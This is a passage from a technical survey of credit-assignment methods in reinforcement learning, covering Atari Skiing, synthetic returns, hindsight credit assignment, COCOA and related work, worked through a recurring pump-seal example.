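Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, give the whole run to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after it ends. The model names the earlier events that explain each outcome and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. They call this an *explanatory world model*. A simple program then moves the reward to the named events in proportion to their weights, keeping the total reward the same. It can repeat the process for the events that explain those events.

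They tested it in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. The agent received all rewards for these achievements as one sum at the end. PPO alone stayed close to random play. With episodes of at most 150 steps, LaRe and the explanatory model had similar scores. At 1,000 steps, the explanatory model scored about twice as much as LaRe. Its scores rose with episode length, while LaRe's did not.

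Much of the delay here is again a delay in reporting. In one run, the final 4 points were 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone, so someone who knows the game can mostly reconstruct the total from the log. The comparison with LaRe moved the reward only once, from the end of the run to the events it was given for. The table and the pickaxe that made the later achievements possible got no credit until the reward was moved a second time.

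The word game WordCraft tests real dependencies better, because the agent must combine items to make others that it needs for a target. All methods solved the easy version. On the hard one, which needs a longer chain of combinations, the explanatory model did nearly as well as a version given the true recipes, LaRe barely learned, and PPO did little better than random.

Its success depends on familiar names. On film recommendations it did worse with the titles hidden, and on a set of short videos with anonymous labels it did worse than ordinary step-by-step rewards. The label "cheap seal" in a log gives a model much more evidence of a likely cause than "part A" does.

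The conservative rule also makes it hard to attribute part of an outcome to luck. The program rescales the weights to add up to 1, so if the model gives the cheap seal a weight of 0.5 and lists nothing else, the seal still gets the full −100. This does no harm over many runs if the model also lists the seal whenever a sound one bursts, because the cheap seal then gets −50 on average and the sound seal gets −10. But a language model may not identify a sound seal as suspicious and may pick a valve instead, which would then get −100 for an accident it had no part in.

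Moving rewards after a run has finished carries a further risk, because an explanation of a finished run uses information from every step. RUDDER's prediction at step 1 uses only what has happened by step 1, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred it for this reason to techniques that also use later information. Suppose somebody runs the pump dry at step 60 and it bursts, but the model attributes the burst to the seal. The −100 moves to step 1, which leaves the total correct. But if a program evaluates step 60 by the rewards that follow it, running the pump dry gets no penalty, even though it caused the burst.

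### Twelve prompts and one weekly score

A planned health trial has to deal with benefits and harms that arrive at different times. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a heart patient a suggestion to be active. The 12 decisions share one weekly score for how the patient feels about physical activity. A well-timed prompt can raise that week's score, but too many prompts can make the app seem less useful, which lowers engagement and the score the following week. These effects can carry over into later weeks.

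About 75 patients are to use the program for 36 weeks in a trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. Liu and colleagues first compared several designs in a simulation based on 28 participants in an earlier study. Their redistribution method splits the weekly score over the 12 decisions using measurements taken after each one, such as the number of steps in the next four hours. A second technique, *reward shaping*, adds a bonus when the app's estimated usefulness to the patient rises and a penalty when it falls, so a loss of goodwill is penalized before it affects the score.

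Neither the standard learning program nor shaping alone did better than sending prompts at random. Only shaping and redistribution together did. The gain was small in the basic simulation and in a version where prompts were more burdensome. It became clear only when the researchers strengthened the benefits, including the link from prompts through steps to the weekly score.

The method thus did best where a decision had a visible early effect, and had less success with burden, the delayed harm in this study. Redistribution divides each week's score only among that week's decisions, so it can't blame a prompt for a drop in the score two weeks later. The prompt can be blamed for that drop only through the estimate of usefulness, and Liu and colleagues note that the data on burden are weaker and sparser than the data on how patients feel. They also found that a program with a weekly discount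 factor of γ = 0.5 did worse than one with γ = 0.9, because it gave almost no weight to anything more than two weeks ahead.

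## Atari Skiing: penalties announced at the end of the run

In Skiing, an Atari 2600 game, the player steers a skier downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Every missed gate carries a five-second penalty, but the game adds these penalties only when the skier reaches the finish. Until then, as Wang and Ueda (2021) explain in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, each step brings only a small negative reward for the time it takes. A nearly perfect run lasts about 500 steps.

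The score is the total time in hundredths of a second, with a minus sign. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives −3,272 as the best possible score, −4,337 as the human benchmark and −17,098 for random play. A random run takes about 1,300 steps, or 87 seconds, so the rest of its score comes from about 17 missed gates. Luck matters much less here than for the pump, because each penalty follows from a particular miss. But the final sum doesn't show which gates the skier missed or which turn caused each miss.

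### A skier that never arrives

With γ = 0.99, a gate missed 500 steps before the finish has a weight of 0.0066, so its five-second penalty counts as 0.03 seconds. Wang and Ueda point out that a low discount factor also makes stalling attractive, because a slower run postpones the penalty. A step lasts about a fifteenth of a second, so the discounted penalty for never finishing is 100/15, or 6.7 seconds. Crossing the line after two missed gates adds 10 seconds. An agent that maximized the discounted return perfectly would therefore stop on the slope after its second miss.

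Some results look like this. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports four agents that scored below random play after 10 million frames. One, MR.Q, averaged exactly −30,000 over ten runs, which corresponds to 300 seconds, or 4,500 steps, on the slope.

Many Atari agents also clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so that rewards have a similar scale across games. In Skiing, clipping shrinks the entire final penalty to the size of the time penalty for one step, and Wang and Ueda conclude that an agent with clipped rewards can't learn the game. Rainbow, a well-known agent that clips rewards, scored −12,958, about what a fast run would score if it missed 19 gates.

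Agent57, built at DeepMind, was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. The agent trains 32 policies at once, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and different bonuses for reaching new situations. A controller chooses which policy to run by comparing the policies' recent undiscounted scores. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a high discount factor, at which an early miss keeps about 95% of its weight.

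Agent57 discounts the final penalty so little that it still affects the value of early decisions. It relies on ordinary value learning to divide the penalty among them and has no special method for doing so. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that an older agent, R2D2, also passed the human level in Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but this setting made it very unstable across the full set of games. They attribute the enormous amount of play needed to the high variance of returns when the discount factor is so high.

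### Synthetic returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, try to link the penalty directly to the states that predict it. Their program stores a representation of every state so far in the episode and trains three networks, b, c and g, to predict the current reward. The loss is

[rₜ − g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) − b(sₜ)]²

where the sum runs over all states before step t. The baseline b(sₜ) is the part of the reward that the current state predicts. Each c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate g(sₜ), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the earlier states count towards this particular reward.

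The program then trains its policy on a new reward:

r̃ₜ = αc(sₜ) + βrₜ

Here α and β are fixed weights. Since c depends only on the state it evaluates, the program can compute it without waiting for the penalty. The contribution acts as a "synthetic return", and TD learning only has to propagate it back over the few steps that led to that state.

For Skiing, the researchers split the loss in two:

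[rₜ − b(sₜ)]² + [rₜ − b(sₜ) − Σ g(sₖ)c(sₖ)]²

The second part treats b as fixed, so the baseline first predicts as much of the reward as it can and the contributions explain only the remainder. (The paper prints the gate inside the sum here, as a function of the earlier state, which may be a slip.)

In the pump example, suppose only the state right after the choice shows which seal was chosen. The baseline at step 100 settles at the average of −30, and the remainder is fit by contributions of −20 for the cheap seal and +20 for the sound one, which are the correct advantages. With the single loss, a baseline of −10 and contributions of −40 for the cheap seal and 0 for the sound one would fit just as well.

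Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, a standard agent that learns a policy and a critic from many copies of a game at once. They set β to 0 for Skiing, so the policy learned from the contributions alone. The agent reached human-level performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while Agent57's best run needed 43.5 billion. IMPALA without synthetic returns failed to learn the game.

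That comparison favors the new method because its result comes from the best four of 40 runs, each with randomly drawn settings. The researchers stopped the less promising runs early, but 40 full runs of 1.5 billion steps would total 60 billion, more than Agent57's best run took (though Agent57's figure also omits any tuning). Results varied considerably even between runs with similar settings. The experiment shows that synthetic returns can solve Skiing, but a single run cannot be relied on to do so.

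### Catch and Key-to-Door

Smaller tasks show more clearly where the credit goes. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle on a 7 × 7 grid to catch falling balls, 20 per episode. Raposo and colleagues withheld all points until the end of each episode. With synthetic returns, the agent caught all 20 balls after 60 million steps, while plain IMPALA averaged 13 after 200 million. The synthetic return rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss, so the model had recovered the withheld points. Adding more balls made plain IMPALA perform worse but barely affected the agent with synthetic returns.

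Key-to-Door has a long delay, like Catch, but adds unrelated rewards. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced the task in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. In the version that Raposo and colleagues used, the agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, which earns nothing. It then spends 60 steps collecting apples for 1 point each before reaching a door, which opens only with the key and is worth 5 points. Plain IMPALA learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key reliably. With synthetic returns, the agent did both, and the contribution spiked when it picked up the key.

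Two variants replace the final prize with penalties. In one, the agent gets 0 points for opening the door but loses 1 point for every step in the last room. The method still assigned the key a positive contribution, because the key shortens the agent's time there. In the other, the agent loses 1 point for opening the door with a yellow key, 2 for opening it with a red key, and 5 for failing to open it. The agent learned to take the yellow key. The method can therefore credit a choice for reducing a later harm, even when every possible outcome is bad.

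Hung and colleagues had solved their own version with *temporal value transport*. Their agent stores a memory of each step and learns to retrieve the memories that help it predict future reward. When it retrieves a memory strongly enough at step t′, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward at each earlier step t:

rₜ ← rₜ + α · w(t) · V̂(t′ + 1)

Here w(t) is the share of attention on the memory of step t, and α is 0.9 in one experiment. Steps within 1/(1 − γ) of the retrieval get no bonus, because ordinary TD learning covers them. If the pump's program retrieves the memory of fitting the seal at step 99 and its final estimates are correct, fitting a cheap seal receives −45 and fitting a sound one receives −9.

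The variance of unrelated rewards hides the effect of the early choice. Hung and colleagues found that even a simple agent with γ = 1 could learn Key-to-Door when the rewards from apples varied little, but it did worse as they varied more. Value transport skips the apple rewards, which made the variance of the return in the first room almost 100 times smaller. The method also handled a task in which every outcome was a loss, of 1, 10 or 20 points. But it can also transport value to irrelevant memories, and the agent that used it did slightly worse on one of a set of ordinary tasks than the same agent without it.

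Raposo and colleagues object that value transport moves the whole value estimate back instead of working out how much each earlier state contributed. This makes it unsuitable for Catch, where each ball accounts for only a small part of the total reward. The earlier and later moments must also be in the same stretch of training data, which is impractical for a game as long as Skiing.

A better memory is not enough to replace such methods. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* compared two kinds of memory network, LSTMs and Transformers, on Key-to-Door. Larger Transformers helped greatly at delays of up to 120 steps, but both kinds of agent had trouble at 250 steps.

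### Which state takes the blame

If several earlier states predict the same reward, the model doesn't determine which of them gets the credit, as Raposo and colleagues acknowledge. If the seal is visible in every state from step 2 to step 99, the model can predict the burst equally well by putting −20 on the state right after the choice, −20 on the state at step 60, or about −0.2 on each of the 98 states. If the blame falls on step 60, TD learning has to carry it back to the choice of seal, and with γ = 0.99 it arrives there as −11.

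If the state at step 100 also shows the seal, the baseline can account for the whole difference between the seals, leaving no blame for the choice. RUDDER has the same problem with explaining away. This is one of many possible solutions under the single loss, but it is the expected solution under the two-stage loss because the baseline learns first.

Skiing itself should be vulnerable because the top of the screen shows how many gates the skier has not passed. At the finish, a good enough baseline could predict the whole penalty from that number. The method's success suggests that the baseline did not use the counter well. If so, a better network might have made the attribution worse, which could be one reason results varied so much between runs.

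The gate also relies on the assumption that each earlier state matters for a reward at only one later moment. Suppose a cheap seal caused an extra expected loss of 40 at each of three later moments. Its advantage would be −60, but a contribution of −20 with the gate fully open three times would fit all three losses, so the seal would get a third of the blame it should. The scale of the contributions is also arbitrary, since a half-open gate with a contribution of −40 predicts the same loss as a fully open one with −20.

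Pignatelli and colleagues criticize the method because it is stable only in a narrow range of settings and assumes that only one action deserves credit. The spread between runs supports the first criticism. The second seems too strong, because the model credited many separate catches in one episode of Catch. However, Catch and Skiing suit the model unusually well. It assumes that the final total is a simple sum, as it is in both games, with one point per catch or five seconds per gate. It cannot represent two mistakes that are harmless separately but cause an accident together.

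### Skiing since 2021

Ordinary value learning soon outperformed synthetic returns on Skiing. Wang and Ueda used C-DQN, a form of Q-learning whose loss cannot rise when the program refreshes the copy of the network that supplies its targets. This kept learning stable with γ at about 0.9998. After 200 million frames, C-DQN scored −3,697, better than the human benchmark. With the usual loss and the same settings, the score was −29,751. Wang and Ueda chose the settings to suit the game's long delay, and acknowledge that this makes a comparison with Agent57 unfair.

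*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) improved Agent57. The new agent, MEME, updates its estimates towards those of its newest network instead of an older copy, with a safeguard against large changes. It also softens the rule in Watkins's Q(λ) that resets the traces, so that they continue after an action rated almost as good as the best. Agent57 needed 721 times as many frames as MEME to reach the human level in Skiing, the largest difference in any of the 57 games. Skiing was one of eight games used to tune MEME, but the same settings worked for all 57.

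| Agent | Frames to reach the human level in Skiing |
|---|---|
| Agent57, average of its runs | 78 billion |
| Agent57, best run | 43.5 billion |
| IMPALA with synthetic returns, best four of 40 runs | under 1.5 billion |
| C-DQN | at most 200 million |
| MEME | about 110 million |

(The table treats the "steps" that Raposo and colleagues count as single frames, which fits their figure for Agent57.)

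Neither C-DQN nor MEME divides the final penalty among earlier states. TD learning could evidently handle a delay of 500 steps once the discount factor was high enough and the estimates stayed stable. Skiing is therefore weaker evidence for synthetic returns than Key-to-Door, where unrelated rewards would add noise to the return even without discounting.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent that learns skills lasting many steps, so it has fewer decisions to credit or blame. It achieved the best results so far among agents that learn from a single stream of play on a set of ten hard games, including Skiing. Its largest gains were in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where finding any reward is hard.

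Models trained on many tasks can also fail at Skiing. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one such model, JAT, scored −17,007, and −16,111 after being adjusted during play. Both scores are close to those of random play.

Other researchers change the reward. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, offers a version of Skiing that rewards each gate as the skier passes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses a reward based on direction, speed and changes in the score. These rewards remove the delay but can introduce new faults. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a reward based on the distance to the two flags of the next gate taught the skier to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

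## Hindsight credit assignment: asking which choices the outcome makes more likely

Most of the methods so far predict forwards, from a choice or a state to the harm that may follow. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) start from an outcome and estimate the probability that the agent took each possible action earlier. If cheap seals are more common among burst pumps than among pumps in general, a cheap seal makes a burst more likely, and comparing the two proportions shows by how much.

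### From the burst back to the seal

The *hindsight distribution*, h(a | x, y), is the probability that the agent took action a in state x, given that it later reached state y. Harutyunyan and colleagues divide it by π(a | x), the probability of the action under the policy. Bayes' rule gives this ratio its meaning. The probability that a run contains both action a and outcome y equals P(a) × P(y | a), and it also equals P(y) × P(a | y). Dividing both expressions by P(a) × P(y) gives

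h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y | x, a) / P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome after the action, divided by the outcome's probability over all runs from that state. The ratio is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely, below 1 if it makes the outcome less likely, and 1 if it makes no difference.

Suppose the program can detect that the pump has burst but not which seal is in it. In 100 typical runs, 25 of the 50 cheap seals burst and 5 of the 50 sound ones do. A burst pump therefore has a cheap seal with probability 25/30, or 5/6. The policy fits a cheap seal half the time, so the ratio for the cheap seal is (5/6)/0.5, or 1.67, the same as 0.5/0.3. The ratio is 0.33 for the sound seal and 1 for every option at steps 2 to 99.

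The *state-conditional* formula for the advantage weights each later reward by the distance of this ratio from 1:

A(x, a) = r(x, a) − r̄(x) + E[Σ (h(a | x, xₖ)/π(a | x) − 1) γᵏrₖ]

Here r(x, a) is the expected immediate reward for the action, and r̄(x) is the average immediate reward under the policy. The sum runs over all later steps k, with states xₖ and rewards rₖ. For the cheap seal, each burst contributes (1.67 − 1) × (−100), or −66.7. Bursts occur in 30% of runs, so the average over all runs is −20, which is the correct advantage. For the sound seal, each burst contributes +66.7, which averages +20 over all runs.

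A single burst changes the estimates for both seals, even though the pump had only one. The program can therefore learn about an option from runs in which it chose another. The 98 irrelevant choices get a charge of exactly 0 after every burst, unlike in a Monte Carlo estimate. The small random rewards also disappear from the estimate for the seal, because the seal doesn't affect them.

The *return-conditional* formula replaces the later state with the return Z and uses only the runs in which the agent took the action:

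A(x, a) = E[(1 − π(a | x)/h(a | x, Z)) Z]

If we ignore the small rewards, a burst after a cheap seal gives (1 − 0.5/0.833) × (−100), or −40. Half of the runs with a cheap seal end in a burst, so the average is again −20. A burst after a sound seal gives (1 − 0.5/0.167) × (−100), or +200. This rewards a seal for failing, which looks odd, but it happens in only one in ten runs with a sound seal. The other nine have a return of 0 and contribute nothing, so the average is +20, as it should be.

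| Event | Charge to the cheap seal | Charge to the sound seal |
|---|---|---|
| State-conditional, any burst | −66.7 | +66.7 |
| Return-conditional, burst after a cheap seal | −40 | none |
| Return-conditional, burst after a sound seal | none | +200 |
| Average with either formula | −20 | +20 |

The program doesn't know h in advance, so it trains a network to predict which action was taken, given the earlier state and the later outcome. This is ordinary classification. It can be easier than predicting which of many possible states will follow a choice, since a given state often has only a few plausible causes.

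### Three small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both formulas on three tasks, learning h alongside the policy and averaging results over 100 runs. They compared the formulas against a standard policy gradient, with or without a critic.

In Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain of five states, and at each one it can step to the next state or jump straight to the goal. It receives a reward of -1 for every step and 1 for reaching the goal. The state-conditional method learned to jump sooner than the standard one. The paper also estimates the advantage of jumping from 1,000 runs under a fixed policy. When the policy rarely jumped, the standard estimate was poor because few runs contained a jump. The hindsight estimate stayed closer to the true value because runs along the chain reach the same goal and so provide evidence about jumping.

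The Delayed Effect task is nearly the same as the pump example. The agent chooses between two actions, passes through states that look the same whichever it chose, and ends with a reward or a penalty of 1. With a chain of five states and no noise, a critic that looked only three steps ahead could not learn the task, because its estimates came from the states that look alike. Monte Carlo returns solved that problem but did worse when a shorter chain had random rewards, with a standard deviation of 2, in the middle. The state-conditional method was the most robust to this noise. The return-conditional method did about as well as the standard one, because the random rewards are part of the return and the network has to learn their distribution too.

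The state-conditional method also learned the version in which the critic looks only three steps ahead. This is surprising because, if two states look the same, a perfect h equals π there and assigns no credit. According to an appendix, the method worked because h was imperfect. The hindsight network shifts quickly towards whichever action the agent has been taking, while the policy changes more slowly. When the agent favours the bad action, h exceeds π for that action at the same time as the critic's estimate is negative, so the action gets blame. The effect persisted across different learning rates and starting points, but it is weak support for the theory, which assumes an accurate h.

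The third task, Ambiguous Bandit, has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the rewards in the two states have means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A single reward is therefore weak evidence of which action is better. Both hindsight methods improved on the standard method. When the researchers hid the identity of the state, only the return-conditional method still improved on it.

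These tasks isolate the intended benefits well, but they have only a handful of states. The return-conditional results were also sensitive to how many bins the team sorted the returns into (three in one experiment and ten in the others). Harutyunyan and colleagues left open whether the methods would work with large networks and detailed states.

### When the later state gives the seal away

The pump's state, as originally defined, includes the seal. If the program uses this full state for the burst pump, h is 1 for the seal that was fitted and 0 for the other. The cheap seal then receives (2 − 1) × (−100), or −100, when a pump with a cheap seal bursts, and +100 when a pump with a sound seal bursts.

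| What the program sees at the end | Charge to the cheap seal, burst with a cheap seal | Charge to the cheap seal, burst with a sound seal | Average per run | Standard deviation per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burst | −66.7 | −66.7 | −20 | 31 |
| The burst and the seal | −100 | +100 | −20 | 51 |

The estimate is still right on average, but the program needs about 2.8 times as many runs for the same precision. The small random rewards also enter the estimate again. Every state from step 2 to step 99 shows the seal, so the ratio is 2 or 0 at each of them, and the program credits the seal with unrelated rewards.

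Meulemans, Schug and colleagues call these *spurious contributions* in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023). They prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state-conditional method is equivalent to REINFORCE. REINFORCE is the most basic policy gradient, and it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. If the pump's state also included a log of every valve and reading, each of the 98 irrelevant choices would get as much blame for a burst as the seal.

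This is a serious problem because an agent needs detailed states to act well. A camera image or a long text usually differs slightly after almost any action. The state-conditional method works worse as the state becomes a better record of what happened, but a critic needs that record to keep track of the seal.

### Conditioning on the reward

Meulemans and colleagues replace the later state with a *rewarding outcome*, u, which can be the reward itself. Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), multiplies each later reward by a contribution coefficient:

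w(x, a, u) = h(a | x, u)/π(a | x) − 1

For a reward of −100, h is again 5/6 and the coefficient for the cheap seal is 0.67, even if the program can observe the seal. The estimate remains unbiased as long as u contains everything in the later state and action that helps predict the reward. They also prove that leaving further details out of u never increases the variance when a task gives a reward only at the last step and only the first choice is being learned. In that setting, using the reward alone as u gives the lowest variance and REINFORCE gives the highest.

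The extra detail does harm because it separates outcomes with the same loss. When the program is given the outcome "burst with a cheap seal", it acts to make only that outcome rarer, and so credits the sound seal with +100, as if sound seals never burst. When it is given only a loss of 100, it accounts for both kinds of burst.

The main experiment uses a one-dimensional version of Key-to-Door in which the agent can pick up the key only at the first step. In the version with 100 steps, the treasure behind the door is worth 0.04 and each apple is worth either 0.02 or 0.18, at random. If the agent picks every apple, the standard deviation of their total value is about 0.8, some 20 times the value of the treasure.

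With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a policy gradient with perfect action values. Both 2019 methods, given the exact h, barely improved on REINFORCE. The state shows whether the agent has the key, so the state-conditional method credited picking up the key for every apple. COCOA also learned fastest when all methods had to learn their networks from experience. As the team lengthened the track from 20 to 100 steps, the other methods collected the treasure less often, while COCOA's results stayed fairly stable. Li and colleagues likewise rate COCOA as giving no credit to actions that have no effect.

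COCOA also did best in a task with interleaved delays, where the agent makes choices in five contexts and receives the reward for each choice only after making choices in other contexts. COCOA learned that choices in one context affect only the rewards for that context.

Despite its name, the method estimates average effects. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a true counterfactual would also hold outside influences fixed. Confounding can also distort the coefficient. If the log omits the seal, the harmless inspection has a ratio of 0.42/0.30, or 1.4, so it receives −40 for each burst. This averages to −12, the same false blame it received from a critic.

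### Equal costs and exact bills

A reward is a crude label for an outcome because different events can produce the same reward. Suppose that a power cut at step 60 also reduces the reward by 100, occurs in 30% of runs and has nothing to do with the seal. COCOA can't distinguish the two losses by their size, so it assigns the cheap seal −33 for each burst and −33 for each power cut. The average is still −20, but some of the blame now depends on whether the power fails.

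Meulemans and colleagues tested this by giving the treasure the same value as one of the apples, and COCOA's results got noticeably worse. They also built a version that first trains a network to predict rewards and then uses that network's internal features as u. This version could distinguish treasure from apples, and the change in value hardly affected its results.

The learned features also help when the severity of a harm changes. In another test, the treasure became poisonous after 60,000 episodes. The version with learned features adapted almost at once, because the key still led to the treasure and only the treasure's value had changed. Methods that estimate expected returns had to relearn many values. In the pump example, if the cost of a burst rose from 100 to 50,000, the coefficient would stay at 0.67 and the blame assigned to the cheap seal would rise immediately.

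The opposite problem arises when rewards are too precise. If a burst with a cheap seal always cost 101 and one with a sound seal always cost 99, the reward would identify which seal was used, and the charges would return to about −100 and +100. Repair bills recorded to the penny could easily have this effect. Meulemans and colleagues suggest sorting rewards into bins or adding random noise to them, which lowers the variance but introduces some bias.

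### Noise at the moment of choice

COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards. Like REINFORCE, it credits an action with its whole immediate reward, so each of the pump's valve choices gets credit for the random reward at its own step. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise can dominate learning even when h is exact. Its method, R-HCA, applies the ratio to the immediate reward too. A random reward that no action can influence has a ratio of 1, so it drops out.

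One experiment tested R-HCA on a 50-step version of the umbrella test, where only the first action matters. The agent receives random rewards of −0.08 or 0.12 along the way and a final reward of 0.02 or −0.02. R-HCA learned fastest, followed by COCOA, and both beat standard methods with a critic. The state-conditional method did no better than the critic-based methods.

In a second task, the agent has to catch a fruit that falls through 40 rows, but its paddle responds only during the first few steps. The reward is 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. When the agent also received random rewards of ±1.5 along the way and the paddle froze after four steps, the standard method failed almost completely and R-HCA did well. With random rewards of ±0.5, the standard method was best in nearly all versions, including many with a long delay. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft gets frequent feedback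 on its speed and tilt, all the hindsight methods fell far behind.

Delay alone therefore doesn't justify replacing a critic. Hindsight helps most when large, irrelevant rewards come between the choice and its consequence. The pump's random rewards are tiny compared with a burst, so these results favour an ordinary critic for the pump, provided the critic's inputs include the condition of the seal.

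### Taking luck out of the comparison

Conditioning on a burst doesn't separate bad luck from a bad choice. Zhang makes the same point about hindsight methods for language-model agents. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses later information to measure the luck. In its example, Alice joins a soccer game with strangers and plays badly, but an excellent teammate, Megan, wins it for them. An ordinary method rewards everything Alice did. Once Megan's skill is known, the expected result rises to a nearly certain win, so Alice gets almost no credit for it.

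Their method, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), estimates the advantage as

Â = G − V(x, Φ)

where G is the return and Φ is information from later in the run. Suppose that the pump's log records the water pressure at step 100, which doesn't depend on the seal. Extreme pressure, in 10% of runs, bursts either seal. High pressure, in 40%, bursts only a cheap one. At normal pressure, neither bursts.

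| Pressure | Share of runs | V(x, Φ) | Charge to a cheap seal | Charge to a sound seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 10% | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 40% | −50 | −50 | +50 |
| Normal | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are −20 and +20, and neither seal gets blame for a burst that would have happened anyway. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such estimates are unbiased and never have higher variance than those from the usual comparison with V(x). For the pump, the average squared estimate falls from 2,100 to 1,000.

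The proof requires Φ to be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent took it. If Φ were the burst itself, V(x, Φ) would be −100 after every burst, and the cheap seal would never get any blame. Someone who knows the task can choose a suitable Φ by hand, such as the pressure. Otherwise a network has to learn Φ, with a constraint that keeps out information about the agent's actions. This is difficult when most of the evidence about luck also contains information about the choice. Wear on the seal, for example, depends on both the pressure and the type of seal.

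### Learning from a few bursts

All the hindsight formulas above assume that h is accurate. Suppose the program has data on six bursts, five of them after cheap seals, which happens to match the true share. For any of the 98 irrelevant choices with two equally likely options, the probability that at least five of the six bursts follow the same option is 14/64, or 0.22. About 21 of those choices would then appear at least as much to blame as the seal. After 30 bursts, 25 of them following cheap seals, probably none of them would.

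In the extreme case, after only the first burst, a network that simply fits the data would set h to 1 for every action in that run, so all 99 choices would look equally responsible. To limit this, Meulemans and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues give the hindsight network the current policy as an input. In R-HCA's design, h stays equal to π unless the network learns a correction. Irrelevant choices then start with no blame, but so does the seal, and only data from more bursts can distinguish them.

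Meulemans and colleagues also tested how accurate h has to be. They multiplied the exact values by random factors with a standard deviation of up to 0.3, and COCOA's training signal remained better than that of ordinary advantage estimates over a wide range of errors. But estimating h from only six bursts can easily produce larger errors. If an option has a true h of 0.5 and happens to precede five of the six bursts, its estimated h is 0.83.

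The return-conditional formula divides by h, so it is particularly prone to large errors when h is small. There is about a one-in-six chance that the first ten bursts all follow cheap seals. A network trained on those ten might put the probability that a burst followed a sound seal at 0.02 instead of 0.17. If the next burst did follow a sound seal, the formula would give that seal +2,400 instead of +200. The state-conditional formula divides by π instead, which does no harm in training because a policy gradient multiplies each action's estimate by a term proportional to π, cancelling the division.

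The return-conditional formula can be wrong even when h is exact, because it requires that every action can produce every possible return. If sound seals never burst, the cheap seal correctly gets −25 on average, but the sound seal gets 0 instead of +25. Meulemans and colleagues demonstrate the same bias with just two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives a reward of −2.

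*Hindsight-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) tries to stabilize the return-conditional formula by avoiding the division. It adapts a technique for comparing two policies from recorded data and trains a network to estimate the ratio π/h within fixed limits. In a small grid world, diamonds add 20 to the agent's score and fires subtract 100, but the agent sees only the total at the end. Hindsight-DICE quickly reached the maximum score. PPO settled on a worse policy, and PPO with directly calculated ratios was very unstable.

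The ratios at one position in the grid show the drawback of this stability. From there, moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond.

| Action and final return | Direct ratio | Hindsight-DICE ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left, −100 | 0.006 | 0.139 |
| Left, 69 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Right, −100 | 4.019 | 0.139 |
| Right, 69 | 1.949 | 0.014 |

After a return of −100, the direct ratios give the move left −99 and the move right +302, while the Hindsight-DICE ratios give both moves −86. With the default settings, the Hindsight-DICE ratio can't exceed 1, so a bad return can never count in favour of an action. For the pump, the sound seal would get at most 0 after a burst instead of +200, which would roughly halve the training signal but leave its direction correct. Velu and colleagues attribute the better results to the smaller variation in the ratios. They also expect the method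 to struggle when returns are only 0 or 1, because the network would see too few different outcomes. The pump's returns are nearly as uniform.

Even a well-trained h goes out of date, because it depends on the policy. Once the program fits the sound seal 90% of the time, the probability that a burst pump has a cheap seal falls from 0.83 to 0.36. If the program kept using 0.83, it would assign the cheap seal −103 on average instead of −36. Ramesh and colleagues consider this a central obstacle because it makes old runs unreliable training data. Velu and colleagues found almost no loss in two tasks when they updated the hindsight models much less often than the policy, in one case 50 times less often. But every run in those tasks ends with an informative score, whereas the pump bursts less often as the policy improves, so the program has fewer bursts from which to relearn h.

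## Skill and luck: eleven methods tested on the same small problems

Researchers usually test a new method on problems they choose themselves, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Li and colleagues, tests eleven methods on the same small problems: its own method, φ-PPO, along with PPO, REINFORCE, RUDDER, synthetic returns, both formulas of hindsight credit assignment, COCOA, CCA, Hindsight-DICE and quantile credit assignment, which compares an action with its alternatives at the same level of luck. The charts leave out Hindsight-DICE, and one of them has Q-learning instead. A program succeeded if it chose the best action with probability above 0.9, in every state where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

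### SkillLuck, Fork and Combinatorial Lock

In SkillLuck, the first of 100 choices leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last choice earns a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines whether the program gets a similar reward or nothing. No other choice has any effect. A program that makes the right last choice earns twice as much on average on the skill branch as on the luck branch, but one that still makes that choice at random earns the same on either.

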